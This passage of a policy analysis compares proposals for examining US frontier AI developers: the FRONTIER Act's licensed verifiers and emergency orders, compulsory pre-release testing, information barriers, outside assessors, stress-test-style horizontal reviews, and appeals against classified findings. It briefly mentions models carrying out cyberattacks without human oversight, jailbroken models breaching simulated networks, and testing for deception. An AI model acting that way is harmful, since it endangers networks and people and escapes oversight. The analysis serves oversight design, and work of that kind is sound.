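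Two developers could still get quite different examinations. Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence, and each developer chooses and pays its verifier. The Commerce Department could narrow the differences through its minimum requirements and revoke a bad verifier's licence, but a verifier that wants repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

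In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. At some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could adopt a similar system for AI developers by having the Commerce Department assign verifiers and use fees to pay them.

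### Emergency orders under the bill

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human oversight.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary found the danger too urgent. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the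 Secretary made new findings. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a right to the evidence behind the June order, but perhaps not in time to use it. Fable 5 came back after about 18 days, while a developer that requested a hearing on the first day might wait 30 days for a decision. Until then, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

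Officials might also avoid the procedure. The bill makes it the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the June order on the risk of foreign military use. A future Secretary could cite that risk and use export controls again. To prevent this, Congress would have to extend the same rights to any federal order that takes a model off the market.

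### What the bill leaves out, and where it stands

Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, calling the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, is more critical, noting that an earlier draft protected whistleblowers and this one does not, although it would let members of the public, including employees, report incidents confidentially. The omission also affects fairness between developers, because officials may learn about a secretive company only from its staff.

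The bill would also displace state laws on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would lose the power to set their own disclosure rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue over violations.

None of this gives government testers a right to access the models. The bill creates a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and doesn't mention CAISI. A separate bill from Obernolte would write CAISI into law and, according to Roll Call, authorise its funding, but making CAISI permanent would not by itself give it access to models.

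The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in. But on 16 September Brett Guthrie, who chairs one of the committees, said a vote might not come until 2027, according to Mark's *No AI regulation until next year* (2026). Mark also reports that OpenAI supports key parts of the bill. If the vote doesn't happen before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

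### Compulsory testing before release

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit to testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a programme in the Energy Department and bar anyone from releasing an advanced model without taking part. On request, a developer would have to hand over the model's weights, code and training data. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, with no second test for size. The bill also covers open-weight releases.

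This comes much closer to giving every developer the same examination. Testers could retrain any covered model or look at its internal activity, including closed ones. The bill also asks for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, so that testers wouldn't know whose model they were testing.

As written, though, the bill sets no pass mark for the examination. A developer could release its model once it had taken part and supplied what the department asked for, however badly the model did. The bill also sets no time limit on testing, so officials could delay a release by asking for more material. Developers would get a formal report on the results, but the bill doesn't provide for a hearing or appeal. The fine for breaking the rules is at least $1 million a day, so a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million could owe a full year's revenue after ten days.

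The Energy Department's national laboratories have nuclear, biological and computing experts, but the laboratories are also customers of AI companies. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI agreed to install a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The testing programme would therefore need protection from the department's interests as a buyer.

The two bills would complement each other fairly well, since one provides audits and hearings and the other gives testers access. The EU's AI Act already combines compulsory access with a right to reply. A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This bill might help the government act faster, but officials would still tend to act first against the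 models they knew best.

### Separating the buyer from the examiner

The United States has separated the promotion of an industry from its safety regulation before. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted civilian nuclear power, regulated its safety, and produced nuclear weapons. At public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the commission's safety criteria. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It assigned research and weapons to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Energy Department, and the regulation of civilian reactors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

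Congress also gave the NRC its own research office and required other agencies to provide research services at the NRC's request. Without these, the NRC would have had to rely on whatever the promoters chose to study. CAISI is in a similar position today with the Pentagon's logs.

The split did not solve everything. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC, and that other operators had received no clear warning about a similar valve failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. The agency that ran the weapons plants also still oversaw them. In 1988, after serious contamination at several sites, Congress created a separate safety board for these plants, which had access to secret facilities but could only make recommendations. A civilian AI examiner with no access to military versions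 of models would leave a similar gap in oversight.

For AI, the split would have to be made in two departments. The NSA decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities and also wants to use them, so another body could make that decision instead. The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports and would also issue emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary would appoint the department's new Under Secretary and have the final say on those orders.

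Complete separation would waste what military users learn. An information barrier could let safety findings out of defence programmes while keeping contract interests away from the evaluators. It might work like this:

1. When a model fails in service, the military user fills in a short notice with the model's version, the kind of task, what went wrong, and how often it happened in how many uses.
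2. A release officer who doesn't work for the programme removes details of the mission and passes the notice on within 30 days. If that is impossible, evaluators with security clearances get a classified version.
3. The evaluators turn the notice into a test and run it on every comparable model, including those that the Pentagon doesn't buy.
4. They receive nothing about prices, bids or contract disputes, and they log any contact with procurement officials.

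The third step keeps the barrier from making detection bias worse. Suppose military logs show that one supplier's model gets dates wrong in 2% of long summaries. If the evaluators add this to the supplier's record without testing other models, they penalise the supplier for having a customer that keeps good logs. If they test every model for the same mistake, they may find that the others make it more often.

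Wall Street offers some evidence on such barriers. After scandals over biased stock tips, American regulators separated banks' research analysts from colleagues who sold services to the companies the analysts rated. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (2009), by Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira, Rong Wang and Tzachi Zach, found that analysts whose banks had business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations. Recommendations also became less informative overall. A barrier can therefore reduce bias without removing it, and some useful knowledge may be lost.

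The AI version could fail if military users don't report faults in a product they chose, or if the release officer treats everything as secret. It also wouldn't stop the White House from putting pressure on both sides.

### Outside assessors

An outside technical body could also check the government's judgment. On 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed this for the NSA's benchmark, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and position to catch mistakes.

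Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are private nonprofit or university organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which would keep the extra cost manageable. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

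This would remove the companies' influence but not the buyer's. The Institute for Defense Analyses centre that Liu names has long worked for the NSA, whose benchmark it would be checking. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute answer to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which Emil Michael headed when he wrote the case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An assessor might easily correct a scoring error but struggle to contradict its main customer about a company the customer distrusts. It would help if the Defense and Commerce departments jointly appointed the assessor for a fixed term.

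Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The criteria might include whether it runs critical infrastructure, can fix flaws quickly and can keep a powerful model secure. A regional hospital network or a small power company could then make a case for early access without already being a customer of a large developer. Publishing the criteria would cost very little and give attackers almost no useful information.

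METR took nearly the opposite approach in its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, the pace was about twice that of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A tester with access only to the public models would have struggled to establish this.

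But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the result. The assessment also covers only one company, which chose to let the assessors in. If rivals are accelerating just as fast in private, Anthropic will look more worrying than they do because it was more open.

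A fair assessor needs to see both the government's secrets, which the research centres would be able to see, and the company's, which METR saw. It needs this access for every comparable developer. Where publication would really help rivals, a second assessor could read the redacted evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

### One test for all, as in banking

Bank supervisors compare firms through horizontal reviews, in which they apply the same test to all comparable firms at the same time. The best-known example is the Federal Reserve's stress test. The first, in 2009, covered the 19 largest American banks and showed that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital (roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses).

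Each year the Fed invents a severe recession and estimates how every large bank would cope. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 33% and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The 22 banks in the test supplied data in a standard format, and the Fed ran it through its own models, so a bank couldn't improve its result by making optimistic forecasts. Projected losses exceeded $550 billion, but every bank stayed above its minimum capital requirement.

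The consequence follows from a published formula:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting ratio − lowest ratio in the test + planned dividends),

where the ratios are capital as a share of assets weighted by risk. A bank that falls from 12% to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% has to hold an extra 3.5%. Officials can't demand 5% from it because they dislike its chief executive.

The Federal Reserve's stress tests provide new information about banks. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), by Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner, found unusually large share-price movements and trading when results came out, especially for riskier banks. But the results can become predictable. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), by Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, found a strong correlation between one year's projected losses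 and the next year's. Banks that can predict a test may prepare for it instead of for a real crisis.

Testing can also push business towards firms outside the test. According to *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020), the banks most affected by stress tests moved their small-business lending away from riskier areas. Smaller banks took over some of that lending, so the total did not fall. If strict AI tests covered only the largest developers, customers who wanted a model with fewer restrictions might move to smaller ones.

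Much of this would carry over to AI. An agency could test all frontier models in the same weeks, under the comparable-test protocol, and publish the results on one day. It could announce the consequences of each result beforehand. For instance, if a jailbroken model completes a simulated attack on a defended network, its developer might have to limit it to vetted customers until the safeguards improve. CAISI would no longer publish reports that single out Chinese models, and no company could complain that it alone was tested.

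Other parts would be harder to copy. Banks report every quarter, but developers release models whenever they are ready. The agency would therefore need to test models already in use in fixed rounds and give each new model the same core test before release. If it kept some tasks secret and reused them, it could put results from different rounds on one scale with the statistical method CAISI already uses. AI also has no equivalent of capital, a single quantity that protects against many kinds of loss, so a model's hacking and biology results would have to stay separate.

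Testing ten developers' models twice a year looks affordable. At CAISI's past average of under $440,000 per evaluation, it would cost up to $8.8 million, almost all of CAISI's annual budget. Deeper tests would cost several times as much, but that is still little compared with what the largest developers spend.

### Answering secret findings

A company can't correct mistakes in evidence it hasn't seen, a problem American courts have dealt with in national-security cases. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farms near a Navy site, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the government should have given the company the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but the company had no right to the classified evidence.

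Two existing procedures can help with the classified part. In criminal trials, the US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge replace a secret document with an unclassified summary if the defendant can make substantially the same defence with the summary. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded person. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, which makes it hard to find an innocent explanation that only that person would know.

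An AI developer would need an engineer as well as a lawyer with security clearance, because the dispute might be about a badly configured tool. The government could fund a pool of cleared engineers and lawyers to represent companies that have no cleared staff. These representatives would see the tests of their own client's model but not the tests of its rivals' models.

The developer's staff without security clearances would get a summary listing the version tested, its settings, the kind of ability found, the range in which the score fell, and what would change the verdict. For example, it could say, "Your model broke into a simulated company network in four of ten attempts, using a tool you supplied." That would give engineers something to check without revealing a secret technique. The FRONTIER Act promises developers all the information behind an emergency order but doesn't explain how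 to handle classified evidence, so it would need a procedure like this.

After the reply, officials who had no part in the original decision should hear any appeal. The Fed's stress tests show that this can work on a technical question. In 2024 Goldman Sachs asked the Fed to reconsider the bank's result, and the Fed cut its required buffer from 6.4% to 6.2% after reviewing how the Fed had treated some past expenses.

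Appeals can also make the system too lenient, because only companies with bad results will appeal. Suppose a test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and correctly flags 80% of dangerous ones. If a developer can clear its model by passing a second, independent test, the share of safe models that stay flagged falls to 1%, but the share of dangerous models that stay flagged also falls, to 64%. Officials should therefore weigh both results together and retest some of the models that passed. If the danger is urgent, officials can keep a temporary restriction in place during a short appeal.

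### Levelling down

The easiest way to make access equal is to limit everyone to the shallowest level that any developer accepts. Testers would then treat the companies alike and miss more dangers. Suppose three models have ten serious flaws each. Deep testing finds 90% of them, moderate testing 50% and testing of the public version 20%:

| Arrangement | Found in A, B and C | Missed in all | Fair basis for comparison |
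|---|---|---|---|
| Only A allows deep testing | 9, 2, 2 | 17 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Equal access at the shallowest level | 2, 2, 2 | 24 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Equal minimum at the moderate level; A allows more | 9, 5, 5 | 11 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Equal access at the deepest level | 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 9, 9, 9 |

Examiners would find the most problems if they had deep access to every model, but the government may not be able to afford this or get such access from foreign developers. Giving every developer the same minimum examination, and going further where a company allows it, works much better than limiting every examination to what the least open company allows, as long as officials compare companies only on the part of the test they all took. Reducing the penalty for problems a company discloses itself would keep a more open company from regretting its openness.

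Evidence from bank supervision suggests that extra scrutiny can benefit the firms that get it. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser found in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) that banks that received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their district took less risk than similar banks elsewhere, without growing more slowly or earning less. Developers that officials examine too lightly may therefore miss out on help as well as criticism.

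### Small firms, leaks and blind spots

Even a modest minimum requirement will burden a small company more than a large one. The government can reduce this burden by paying for the tests, lending engineers to prepare them, and exempting weak models, but not strong models from small developers. Fees proportional to AI spending would be fairer than flat fees. At a rate of 0.02%, a developer that spent $50 million on AI would pay $10,000, and one that spent $10 billion would pay $2 million.

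Wider access also creates more chances for leaks. If five agencies each hold a copy of a model and each has a 1% chance a year of losing it, the chance that at least one copy escapes in a year is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). One shared facility would reduce that to 1%, but a single break-in there could expose every developer's models. Testing on the developer's premises avoids extra copies, and examiners can do most of the work without taking the weights away. The weights are therefore a poor choice for the equal minimum. A minimum consisting of enough testing time, access to safety records and a version of the model without safeguards would be easier to protect.

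A common test can also miss the same risk at every developer. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. It was not due for its first Fed stress test until 2024. Even if the Fed had tested it a year earlier, the main scenario would have been a recession with very low interest rates, which would have raised the value of those bonds.

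An AI agency that tested every model for hacking and none for deception would treat developers equally but could miss the most important danger. To reduce that risk, the agency could reserve part of each round, perhaps a fifth of the tasks, for a second team that chooses its own methods. This would cost more, but the comparison would be no less fair because both teams would apply their tasks to every model. The examiners should also be free to follow up on anything strange they find in one model, provided they then look for it in the others.

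### Which design corrects which distortion

| Design | Distortion it would reduce | What it makes equal | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers opting out; orders without reasons or a hearing | A minimum of reports and audits, by size | Audit fees and staff time | Lenient verifiers; officials use export controls instead |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing | Unequal depth of access | Access, if officials ask everyone for the same material | Delayed releases; protecting weights | No pass mark, time limit or appeal |
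| Separate examiner with an information barrier | Buyers' interests influencing safety verdicts | Tests based on military experience | Duplicate expertise; slower sharing | Users don't report faults; pressure from the White House |
| Research centres checking the NSA's benchmark | Errors in a secret standard | Accuracy of the test, but not who takes it | Time within a 30-day review | Centres depend on the Pentagon |
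| Published trusted-partner criteria | Early access going to existing customers | Rules for applicants | Very low | Officials ignore or bend the criteria |
| Invited assessor, such as METR at Anthropic | Companies understating their own risks | Nothing, unless every developer takes part | Confidential data at risk | Redactions; the open company looks worst |
| Horizontal review | Detection bias; choosing whom to test | A minimum, with the same test and dates | Up to $8.8 million a year for ten developers at CAISI's past average | Predictable tests; shared blind spots |
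| Cleared representatives, summaries and appeal | Mistakes that the developer can't see | The chance to reply | Clearances and a slower process | Vague summaries; only bad results get a second look |
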